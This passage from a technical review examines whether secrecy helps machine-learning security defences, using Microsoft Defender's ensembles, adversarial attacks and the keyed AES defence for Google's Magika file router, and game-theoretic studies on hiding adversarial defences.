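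Attackers can also work out part of the design without testing files. Parikh and colleagues describe a flood of synthetic traffic meant to quickly build a good reputation for a digital certificate, which identifies a program's publisher. The attackers had correctly guessed that the models relied mainly on time, traffic and the certificate. Microsoft noticed because an unusual share of traffic went unclassified. The team then added models that used other features, which the attackers had not planned for, and these models filtered the fake traffic out of the training data.

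### The pollution test

Parikh and colleagues did not measure how detection changed during that attack. Instead, they simulated pollution by adding members that gave random answers, and recorded how the stacked ensemble responded.

| Random members added | Malware detected (%) | Clean files wrongly flagged (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 96.18 | 0.87 |
| 2 | 96.12 | 0.88 |
| 4 | 96.04 | 0.89 |
| 6 | 95.89 | 0.89 |
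| 8 | 95.85 | 0.90 |
| 10 | 95.85 | 0.91 |

Adding ten random members made the ensemble miss about 34 more malicious files in every 10,000. That loss is small, but the test was easy. The slides present the random members as rogue features added in training, so the second-level model could learn to ignore them. An attacker would do better with a member that performs well in training and fails only on the attacker's files. A separate simulation comes closer to this attack, and Parikh and colleagues conclude from it that the ensemble withstands the compromise of one classifier when it is allowed to wrongly flag 1% of clean files.

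Allowing 0.87% false positives is generous. Microsoft's servers answered about 2.3 billion queries a day, so if most of them concerned clean files, that rate would produce some 20 million false alarms daily. One member of the ensemble, at its 0.90 threshold, wrongly flagged only one clean file in a million. The deployed ensemble presumably had to be far stricter than the tested one. A pollution test at 0.87% can't show how many detections the ensemble would lose at a stricter setting.

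The same slides show that such figures can be inflated by features that give away the correct labels. In an hour of live data, an ensemble detected 92.2% of malware. After the team removed those features, detection fell to 82.0% and false alarms rose from 0.26% to 0.37%.

Outsiders have tested a similar design more harshly. The system in *Against All Odds* (Quiring, Pirch and colleagues, 2020) won the defenders' part of a Microsoft competition in which independent attackers tried to evade malware detectors. It combined several different classifiers with a stateful defence, which remembers earlier queries, as Blacklight does. The win is evidence for combining diverse classifiers with a memory of past queries, but not for diversity alone, and the adaptive attacks in *CARE* beat plain ensembles of security detectors.

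### Members that can be public

In late 2018 Microsoft added a kind of model that needs much less secrecy. Attackers often dilute malware with features typical of clean files, and an ordinary model counts those in the file's favour. A monotonic model doesn't. In the simplest case it computes

score = b + Σᵢ wᵢxᵢ, with every wᵢ ≥ 0,

where xᵢ is 1 if the file has feature i and 0 otherwise, wᵢ is the weight of that feature and b is a constant. Adding a feature can then only raise the score or leave it unchanged. An attacker who knows every weight still has to remove malicious features, which may stop the malware from working.

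The monotonic constraint lowers overall detection, because the model ignores real evidence that a file is clean. Microsoft therefore runs the constrained models beside the ordinary ones and feeds both into the stacked ensembles. Microsoft reported having three constrained models and credited one with unique blocks on about 200,000 devices a month. The constraint fits Kerckhoffs's principle better than anything else in this system because it still works after disclosure, although it protects against only one kind of manipulation.

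### A public model inside Gmail

Magika is a neural network that identifies a file's type, such as PDF or JavaScript. Fratantonio, Invernizzi and colleagues (2025) report in *Magika* that it achieves an average F1 score, which combines precision and recall, of 99% across more than a hundred types, with only about 1 MB of weights. Google published the model and its training pipeline. According to Google's *Magika* page, the company uses the model to route files in Gmail, Drive and Safe Browsing to the right scanners, and it handles hundreds of billions of files a week.

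Routing matters because the best scanners are specialised and slow. Gmail first checks a file for known signatures, then uses Magika to determine its type, and then applies the scanner for that type. If Magika mistakes a malicious PDF for another type, the PDF scanner may never run on it, so the attacker only has to fool a small router, which is easier than fooling the scanner.

Nasr, Fratantonio and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System to Transferable Adversarial Attacks*, tested this from inside Google. They used 1,130 files, ten for each of 113 types, and counted an attack as successful if Magika named the wrong type. They measured the difficulty of an attack by the number of bytes changed. Magika reads only 1,536 bytes of each file, 512 each from the beginning, middle and end, so a few bytes can matter even in a very large file.

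Gmail was then running the public model with the same parameters, which Nasr and colleagues confirmed by sending a few samples through Gmail and comparing its behaviour with the public copy. This gave them white-box access to a production system. Changing five bytes misled Magika on 90% of the test files when the files didn't have to keep working. When files in seven common formats had to stay valid, 13 bytes were enough for 90%. With Gmail's permission, they also sent one altered malicious file through the whole pipeline to their own account, and it arrived. That file also had to get past Gmail's other file-type checks, so the 90% applies to the router, not to Gmail as a whole.

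### Hiding which bytes the model reads

Nasr and colleagues then looked for a private version of Magika that would resist attacks built with the public version. Their attacker knows the architecture, the training code and the defence, and has similar training data, but lacks the private model's parameters and secrets.

Retraining with a different random seed gives a model with entirely different parameters. Attacks that changed ten bytes to fool one such model still fooled another 35% of the time. When the attacker trained more of these models and fooled them all at once, the success rate approached that of a direct attack. Changing the architecture as well made attacks harder, but the attacker could regain much of the lost success rate by using more surrogate models and more varied ones.

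Next they hid the preprocessing. The private model still reads 1,536 bytes in three pieces, but from secret positions, each shifted by up to a few hundred bytes. The lengths of the pieces may differ too. Attacks built on a single surrogate transferred far less often, but training up to 4,096 surrogates on randomly chosen positions raised the success rate above 90%.

If each of the three positions has 500 possible values, there are 125 million combinations, or about 27 bits, before counting the lengths. The 4,096 surrogates cover about one combination in 30,000, so the attacker almost certainly never guesses the right one. But the attacker only needs to find changes that work for most choices of position, as Carlini and Wagner did with MagNet's autoencoders.

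An attacker can also narrow down the likely positions by sending test files to the deployed model, then train surrogates on those positions alone, which takes less computation. The positions therefore fail the second test for a legitimate secret that Carlini, a co-author of the Magika study, helped formulate in 2019. Under that test, queries should reveal nothing about the secret.

Nasr and colleagues also tested a different defence, training a private model on adversarial examples with up to 5, 10 or 15 changed bytes. Each version resisted small changes, but attacks that changed more bytes than the training had allowed for succeeded close to 100% of the time. Accuracy on ordinary files also fell, from 99% to 97% when the training allowed ten changed bytes and to below 90% when it allowed 15.

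They also tried altering the public model instead of the private one. Google would fine-tune the published copy so that its gradients point in different directions from the private model's, making it a poor surrogate. The front-end model in AprilPyone and Kiya's keyed ensemble plays a similar role. Again, the fine-tuning worked against an attacker who had only the published copy, but it became less effective once the attacker trained more copies in the same way.

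### One round of AES

The defence Google adopted scrambles the bytes with a secret key, then passes them to a model trained on bytes scrambled with the same key. It divides the 1,536 bytes into 96 blocks of 16 and applies a single round of AES to each block.

Full AES would ruin the classifier because it makes every output byte depend on every byte in the block, so a harmless difference between two PDFs would scramble the whole block differently. In one standard round, a changed input byte affects only four of the 16 output bytes. Identical input blocks also produce identical output blocks, so the model can still learn that PDFs tend to begin with the same block. Nasr and colleagues found that more rounds reduced accuracy significantly, as did a mode of AES that makes each block depend on the one before it.

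A single round would be very weak as encryption, because anyone who saw some blocks before and after it could easily recover the key. The key is safe only because the scrambled bytes never leave Google's servers. Taran and colleagues set the same condition for their keyed image classifiers.

To test the scrambling, Nasr and colleagues trained 512 surrogates with other keys and seeds, then built files that fooled all of them. Even with 50 bytes changed, only 20% of the attacks succeeded against the private model. They suspect some of these were ordinary classification errors, since changing many bytes at random can also confuse the model. The scrambling adds less than a microsecond per file, and Google has deployed it in Gmail.

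The 20% is the strongest result for a secret key in any system described so far, because the attacker trained many surrogates with the defender's own method and a real service now uses the defence. Nasr and colleagues acknowledge that an intruder with the key and the parameters could still fool the model, as could an attacker able to make many queries, and that attacks from unrelated models might transfer. The number of changed bytes is also a rough measure of effort, because most common binary formats leave room for more than 1,000 freely chosen bytes.

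It is also unclear whether the method would suit other tasks. File types differ strongly in their byte patterns, and these patterns partly survive scrambling. Nasr and colleagues think accuracy might drop much more on a harder task.

### How long the secrets last

As with the image keys, replacing any of these secrets means training a new model, so the cost depends mostly on the model's size.

| Secret | What replacing it takes | What weakens it |
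|---|---|---|
| Parameters of Microsoft's server models | Retraining, which Microsoft does daily | Attackers guess features; new models may resemble old ones |
| Parameters of a private Magika | Retraining a 1 MB model | Surrogates trained with other seeds |
| Positions of the bytes Magika reads | New positions and retraining | Many surrogates, fewer if the attacker can query |
| Key for the AES round | New key and retraining | Large changes to the file, or many queries |

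Microsoft says that it retrains its Defender models every day, and that one training cycle may use about 100 million rows of data with 190,000 features each. A stolen copy of a model may still be useful to an attacker after the next retraining, because the Magika tests showed that an attack can carry over between models with completely different parameters. Daily retraining probably helps more by adding new malware to the data than by changing the parameters.

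Magika takes little compute to retrain. Nasr and colleagues trained thousands of surrogates, so Google could presumably draw a new key and train a model for it at any time. The low compute requirement also helps attackers, who can train surrogates without access to Google. Nasr and colleagues don't report how often Gmail changes its key, and their results don't show how many queries an attacker would need to learn enough about one key to get around it.

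### What an attacker learns from a live detector

Both systems give the attacker some feedback. Gmail either delivers an attachment or blocks it, without showing which type Magika assigned or with what confidence. One delivered file is weak evidence about the router because other checks also affect the result, but Nasr and colleagues used a few samples to confirm that Gmail was running the public model.

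Microsoft can change its verdict on a file after an attacker has seen the verdict. On 24 October 2017 a user in St Petersburg downloaded new ransomware called Bad Rabbit. A neural network on Microsoft's servers gave it an 81.6% probability of being malware, below the 90% threshold, so the file ran. Eight more users became victims while the servers detonated the file. A second neural network, which also used the detonation results, then gave it 90.7%, and the servers blocked it for the tenth user, 14 minutes after the first. If an attacker had tested the file at the start and seen it run, that result would have been out of date within 15 minutes.

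A test also gives the defender information. Microsoft argues that attackers must now either skip testing or test where it can watch them. Sanghvi and Blackbird, in *Starving malware authors through dynamic classification*, proposed going further. They look for computers that behave like a malware author's, using patterns in Defender's reports and details of the suspicious files from those computers. If Microsoft blocked every file from such a computer, the owner would know they had been noticed and might move to another machine. So Sanghvi and Blackbird planned to work out how many files Microsoft could block before the owner left. Microsoft would deliberately let some files through to keep getting information, at some risk to anyone those files reached.

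This use of secrecy resembles the argument in Saltzer and Schroeder's footnote that an unfamiliar system makes intruders easier to catch. It doesn't stop a careful attacker from testing on many separate machines, and it does nothing against an attack prepared entirely on surrogate models.

### What Google and Microsoft let others check

Google has kept Magika public. Google's *Announcing Magika 1.0* (2025) introduced a version that recognises more than 200 file types and reported over a million monthly downloads. Gmail's production model now differs from the public one. Nasr and colleagues published the scrambling algorithm and released code for it, but withheld their attack code and could not share Google's training data. Apart from the data, this follows Kerckhoffs's division between a public method and a secret key, so outside researchers can attack the defence using their own keys.

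Nasr and colleagues concede that publishing Magika may have made attacks easier, but it also let people study a real system and led to the repair. The white-box attack was possible because Google ran a model whose parameters were public. Google could have published the same architecture and code while keeping the production model's parameters private. By the paper's measurements, that would have reduced the first attack's success rate from 90% to 35%, but it would not have protected Gmail against anyone willing to train more copies.

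Microsoft's disclosures allow less independent checking. Parikh and colleagues named the members' learning algorithms and reported a pollution test, but an outsider can't rebuild the ensemble without Microsoft's data, which came from over half a billion computers. The figures for detection under pollution come from Microsoft's own simulation.

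## How much hiding a defence is worth: a measurement over 181 models (2025–2026)

Google and Microsoft both hide parts of their malware detectors, but neither has published a figure for how much the secrecy adds. In *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning*, Fenaux, Srinivasa and Kerschbaum (2026) calculated the value of hiding something much smaller, whether an image classifier has any defence against adversarial examples. They conclude that a defender does better to conceal this. Theirs is the strongest quantified case for obscurity in this field, but the benefit they found is small, mostly below half a percentage point.

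### Nine attacks on two kinds of target

Fenaux and colleagues collected 190 public classifiers for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet and dropped nine that didn't work with every attack. Of the remaining 181, 92 were undefended and 89 defended, meaning they were built to withstand adversarial examples, for instance by adversarial training. Eighteen models served as surrogates and the other 163 as targets. The researchers ran nine transfer attacks, which could change each pixel value by at most about 3% of its range on CIFAR-10 and 1.6% on ImageNet.

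The table gives the percentage of pictures that the targets misclassified, averaged over the nine attacks. The first row gives their error rate without any attack.

| Surrogate | ImageNet, undefended target | ImageNet, defended target | CIFAR-10, undefended target | CIFAR-10, defended target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 24.2 | 28.3 | 6.0 | 12.3 |
| Undefended | 57.4 | 30.0 | 77.4 | 14.8 |
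| Defended | 31.3 | 32.3 | 25.3 | 20.4 |

Attacks worked better when the surrogate and the target were both defended or both undefended. On defended CIFAR-10 models, a defended surrogate added 8.1 points to the error rate, 3.2 times the 2.5 points added by an undefended one. On ImageNet the figures were 4.0 and 1.7 points. Against undefended targets, an undefended surrogate was 3.7 to 4.7 times as effective as a defended one.

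The defended surrogate didn't have to use the same defence as the target or be particularly robust. Fenaux and colleagues tried ten more surrogates, one from each tenth of a ranking by robustness, and found no consistent link between a surrogate's robustness and how well its examples transferred.

The pattern has exceptions. The two weakest attacks, BIA and SSAH, did slightly better against defended ImageNet models when they used an undefended surrogate. The LGV attack, which first retrains the surrogate at a high learning rate, fooled undefended CIFAR-10 models 92% of the time using a moderately robust defended surrogate. Fenaux and colleagues suspect that the retraining removes the surrogate's defence.

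### Two games

If matching the target helps, an attacker should want to know whether the target is defended. To measure how much that knowledge helps, Fenaux and colleagues treat attack and defence as a game. The defender deploys an undefended or a defended model, and the attacker uses an undefended or a defended surrogate. The payoff is the share of pictures the target gets wrong. The attacker wants to raise it and the defender wants to lower it, so the game is zero-sum.

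They compare two versions:

- In a Nash game, both players choose at once. The solution is an equilibrium, a pair of strategies from which neither player can gain by changing alone. A strategy may be mixed, which means that the player picks among the options at random with fixed odds.
- In a Stackelberg game, one player moves first and the other sees the move before answering. Here the defender moves first, which represents a defender who discloses whether the model is defended.

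The attacker's payoff in the Stackelberg game minus the payoff in the Nash game is the value of the secret to the defender.

### The ImageNet game worked through

The averages in the table are enough to solve a version of the game by hand, but Fenaux and colleagues do not report this result.

If the defender discloses whether the model is defended, the attacker uses a surrogate of the same kind. The error rate is then 57.4% for an undefended model and 32.3% for a defended one, so the defender deploys a defended model.

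Now suppose that the choice is secret. If the defender always deployed a defended model, the attacker would always use a defended surrogate. But against a defended surrogate an undefended model errs only 31.3% of the time, so the defender would want to switch. If the defender did switch, the attacker would too, and the error rate would jump to 57.4%. No fixed pair of choices is stable, so both sides have to randomise. Let q be the probability that the defender deploys an undefended model. The defender sets q so that the attacker does equally well with either surrogate:

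57.4q + 30.0(1 − q) = 31.3q + 32.3(1 − q).

This gives q ≈ 0.081 and an error rate of about 32.2% on both sides of the equation. Keeping the choice secret lowers the error rate from 32.3% to 32.2%. Before rounding, the difference is 0.08 points, or eight pictures in 10,000.

On CIFAR-10, keeping the defence secret does not lower the error rate. A defended model has a lower error rate than an undefended one whichever surrogate the attacker uses (14.8% against 77.4% with one, 20.4% against 25.3% with the other). The defender therefore always deploys the defended model, the attacker can work that out, and the error rate is 20.4% with or without disclosure.

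Fenaux and colleagues solved the game separately for each attack, using only the defended surrogate of median robustness. They also solved a larger game in which the attacker chooses both the attack and the surrogate. The table shows their values next to those calculated above.

| Value of the secret, in percentage points | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic on the averages | 0 | 0.08 |
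| Mean over the attacks for which it isn't zero | 0.46 (five of nine) | 0.33 (six of nine) |
| Mean over all nine attacks (arithmetic) | 0.25 | 0.22 |
| Largest value for one attack (AutoAttack) | 1.04 | 0.64 |
| Attacker also chooses the attack | 0 | 0.18 |

The last row is the most realistic, since an attacker can switch methods. Secrecy helps most against AutoAttack, but an attacker who transfers examples would choose one of the listed attacks that transfer better. On ImageNet, the attacker's best plan is to use a defended surrogate with the VNI-FGSM attack 95.8% of the time and an undefended surrogate with the OPS attack the rest of the time. The defender's best plan is to deploy an undefended model 11.7% of the time.

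### Why matching matters and the secret doesn't

Matching the defender's choice helps the attacker far more than hiding that choice helps the defender. An attacker who wrongly uses an undefended surrogate against a defended CIFAR-10 model loses 5.6 points, but hiding whether the model is defended still gains the defender nothing, because the attacker can guess. Hiding a choice helps only if the defender has a good reason to vary it.

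A formula makes this exact. Let a and b be the error rates that an undefended surrogate causes on an undefended and a defended target, and let c and d be the rates that a defended surrogate causes on the same two. When neither side has a single best choice and a disclosing defender would deploy the defended model, the value of the secret is

(d − b)(d − c) / (a + d − b − c).

The first factor is how much the attacker gains by matching a defended target. The second is how much better an undefended model does than a defended one against an attacker who has prepared for a defended model. For ImageNet, the formula gives 2.3 × 1.0 / 28.4 ≈ 0.08. The second factor is small, and on CIFAR-10 it is negative, so the secret has no value there.

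On ImageNet, the second factor is positive only because undefended models are more accurate on ordinary pictures, with an error rate of 24.2% without an attack, compared with 28.3% for defended models. Attacks made with the defended surrogate added more errors to the undefended models (7.1 points) than to the defended ones (4.0 points). If the payoff counted only the errors that the attack adds, a defended model would be the better choice against either surrogate, and the secret would be worth nothing on ImageNet either. The same calculation with the paper's figures for each attack gives the secret a value above 0.05 points in only one of 18 cases, AutoAttack on CIFAR-10, where it is 0.27. A defender may reasonably count every error, as the paper's payoff does, but then most of the benefit comes from occasionally running a more accurate model.

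The figures also vary by more than the differences calculated from them. On defended ImageNet targets, the average error rate ranged from 31.8% to 32.7% depending on which of the three defended surrogates the attacker used. This spread is several times the value of the secret. Using only the median surrogate, that value would be 0.02 points instead of 0.08.

Fenaux and colleagues stress that the defender can be worse off even if the attacker learns only that the model is defended, not how. This is a fair point about the principle, but their design could only have found harm or no effect, because moving first in a zero-sum game never helps a player who must commit to one definite option. The design therefore partly guaranteed the finding that disclosure does some harm, and the useful result is the size of that harm.

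Many benchmarks test attacks using only undefended surrogates. An attacker who can use either defended or undefended surrogates causes up to 3.7 times as many errors on CIFAR-10 and 2.2 times as many on ImageNet. Testing with the wrong surrogate could therefore make a secret defence look much better than it is.

### Publishing the odds and hiding the draw

In the study's Stackelberg game, the defender discloses the actual choice. A defender could instead disclose only the odds, for example that 8% of deployments use an undefended model, and keep the outcome of each draw secret. *On Stackelberg Mixed Strategies* (Conitzer, 2016) explains that randomising achieves nothing if the player then reveals the result, because the opponent can respond to that result. If the player commits to the odds and keeps the result secret, the opponent has to respond to the whole mixture.

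Conitzer gives a non-zero-sum game in which the first player gets 1 if both players move at once, 2 by committing to a definite option, and up to 2.5 by committing to odds. In zero-sum games, however, the best odds are the same whether they are announced or kept secret, so an ImageNet defender who announced the 8.1% would still face an error rate of 32.2%. The secret has a small value, and all of it comes from hiding the draw.

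This result is close to Kerckhoffs's principle. The defender can publish both models, the attack data and the odds, and has to protect only the outcome of a random draw, which is easy to replace. *Gaming security by obscurity* (2011) explains the cryptographers' rule using game theory. In a game of imperfect information, players know each other's type but not each other's secrets. In a game of incomplete information, they don't know the type either. Shannon's assumption that the enemy knows the system amounts to treating codebreaking as a game of imperfect information. Fenaux and colleagues show a small gain from hiding a draw, which cryptographers would expect and allow, but they don't show any gain from hiding the design.

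Even the draw is hard to keep secret if the defender makes it once and then runs the same model for months. Attacks using LGV and an undefended surrogate caused errors on 98% of pictures for undefended CIFAR-10 targets and 15% for defended ones, so an attacker can usually tell whether the model is defended by submitting three such pictures. On ImageNet the gap is smaller for the best attack (71% against 30%), but about ten pictures would usually be enough. A fresh draw for every picture, as in MagNet, avoids this problem, but an attacker who can retry may still get one picture misclassified. The study assumes a single attempt.

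### Other measurements of matching

Djilani, Ghamizi and Cordy (2024), in *RobustBlack*, had already found the matching effect on ImageNet with different attacks. Using robust surrogates instead of ordinary ones raised the attack success rate by 6.4 points on average against robust targets, but lowered it by 35 points against an undefended target. BASES, the attack from *Blackbox Attacks via Surrogate Ensemble Search*, had one of the largest gains, with its success rate against one of the most robust models rising from 1.3% to 12.6%. Matching has limits, since even the best adapted attack failed on seven pictures in eight.

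In *Defense That Attacks*, by contrast, Awad, Mohamed and Gomaa (2025) found that adversarially trained surrogates produced the strongest attacks on both ordinary and adversarially trained targets. They built attacks on four architectures and tested them on eight larger ones, using an ordinary and an adversarially trained version of each. The attacker could change each pixel value by up to 6% of its range, four times as much as Fenaux and colleagues allowed on ImageNet. Attacks built on adversarially trained surrogates left ordinary targets with 27% accuracy and adversarially trained targets with 13%, compared with 33% and 48% for attacks built on ordinary surrogates. The attacker's best choice is the same whichever kind of model the defender uses, so hiding the defence is worth nothing here. Oddly, the defender's best choice would be an ordinary model, because it keeps more accuracy against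 the stronger attacks.

That conclusion probably depends on the large changes to the pictures. Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses*, warn that changes this large can damage a picture enough to lower many models' accuracy, even when the models share no weakness. Using a quarter of that limit, they tested purifiers, which try to clean a picture before it reaches the classifier, as MagNet's reformer did. They built examples on one purifier and tried them on others, with the same classifier behind each. The attacks succeeded 80.4% of the time on average, without querying the target.

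Wang and colleagues conclude that switching at random among defences of the same family may protect little, because one adversarial example can fool most of them. They didn't test transfer between families, and their attacker had the right classifier. An attacker who had to guess the classifier too would probably do worse.

Their result concerns the second condition for a valuable secret, that examples which beat one option must fail on the others. Suppose a defender had two equally good defences, and an attack built for one caused 30% errors on it but only 10% on the other. By the formula above, hiding the choice would be worth 20 × 20 / 40 = 10 points, more than a hundred times the ImageNet figure. Fenaux and colleagues similarly say that combining defences that don't transfer to each other may offer much larger gains, though they leave the test to future work. An attacker might still build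 one example against both defences at once. The games in the study don't allow this, even for an undefended and a defended surrogate together. On ImageNet, a joint example would make the secret worthless if it fooled defended targets as often as before and undefended ones one point more often.

### Query attacks and ensembles

Fenaux and colleagues leave out query attacks because they expect operators to stop them by limiting the number of calls. That is a strong assumption, since published attacks on single models need only a few hundred queries. It also favours the mixed strategy, because a query attack works much better on an undefended target and doesn't need to know whether the target is defended.

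Djilani and colleagues report that the Square attack succeeded 79% of the time against an ordinary network and 16% against an adversarially trained one. An operator who follows the ImageNet strategy above deploys an undefended model with a probability of 8.1%. If the operator keeps whichever model is drawn, Square's expected success rate rises by about five points (0.081 × 63), in exchange for a gain of 0.08 points against transfer attacks. The comparison is rough because the numbers come from different models and count errors slightly differently, but the loss is about 60 times the gain.

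Square was also the strongest attack in most of these tests when the others used ordinary surrogates. Against an adversarially trained ResNet50, Square reached 16%, while transfer attacks from ordinary surrogates reached at most 3%.

The study is also limited to one secret, whether a single model is defended, and doesn't test hiding an ensemble's members, weights or voting rule. Its mixed strategy comes closest, since a defender who picks one of two models at random for each picture is running a random ensemble of two. An ensemble that votes would need a separate game, with a row for each surrogate set and a column for each composition. With five members from a pool of 20 and an unknown vote threshold, there would be 77,520 columns. Nobody appears to have measured such a table.

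Djilani and colleagues tested one ensemble that combines an adversarially trained model with an ordinary one, and its members were public. It ranked second among their targets against AutoAttack, a white-box test, but did worse than older models with plain adversarial training against seven of the black-box attacks. They suspect this was because the attackers' ordinary surrogates resembled its ordinary member. An operator who adds an undefended member to surprise attackers may therefore make the ensemble easier to attack, even for someone who knows nothing about it.

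### Who examines a secret system

All these games have one attacker, who is present whether or not the defence is disclosed, but disclosure can also change who looks at a system. Park and Park (2026) model this effect in *The False Allure of "Security by Obscurity"* and reach the opposite conclusion from Fenaux and colleagues.

Their players are hackers who search systems for flaws. Good hackers report what they find so that the owner can fix it, and bad ones exploit or sell it. Each hacker chooses one system to examine, or none. A closed system costs effort to examine, while an open one costs nothing. Whoever finds a flaw first wins, and each hacker's chance of winning is

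pᵢ = w(sᵢ) / Σⱼ w(sⱼ),

where sᵢ is the hacker's skill, w turns skill into a weight, and the sum runs over everyone examining that system. Both groups have the same distribution of skill, but bad hackers usually gain more from a flaw because they can sell it or use it for extortion.

Suppose examining a closed system costs 10, and a flaw is worth 8 to a good hacker and 30 to a bad one. Good hackers will then examine only the open system, but a bad one may examine the closed system. Park and Park prove a general version of this for many hackers and many systems. With enough hackers, a good hacker is more likely to be the first to find the flaw in any open system than in any closed one, and a bad hacker is less likely to be. The number of hackers need not be large, because the chance that nobody examines a system falls quickly, to below 1% when five hackers examine it on average.

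The proof requires at least some good hackers who can examine open systems at no cost. If examining them costs every hacker a little, the theorem may fail when the number of hackers becomes very large, though Park and Park expect the result to hold for realistic numbers. The proof also assumes that owners can repair the flaws researchers report, which suits software better than classifiers. The owner of a classifier can't remove the weakness behind an adversarial example as easily as a software owner can remove a bug, so a good hacker's win protects the classifier's users less.

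Some reports lead to a repair, as the attack on Gmail's file router did. Neither side of the argument has measured how many useful reports secrecy prevents, so that loss can't yet be compared with the 0.18 points that Fenaux and colleagues found for ImageNet.
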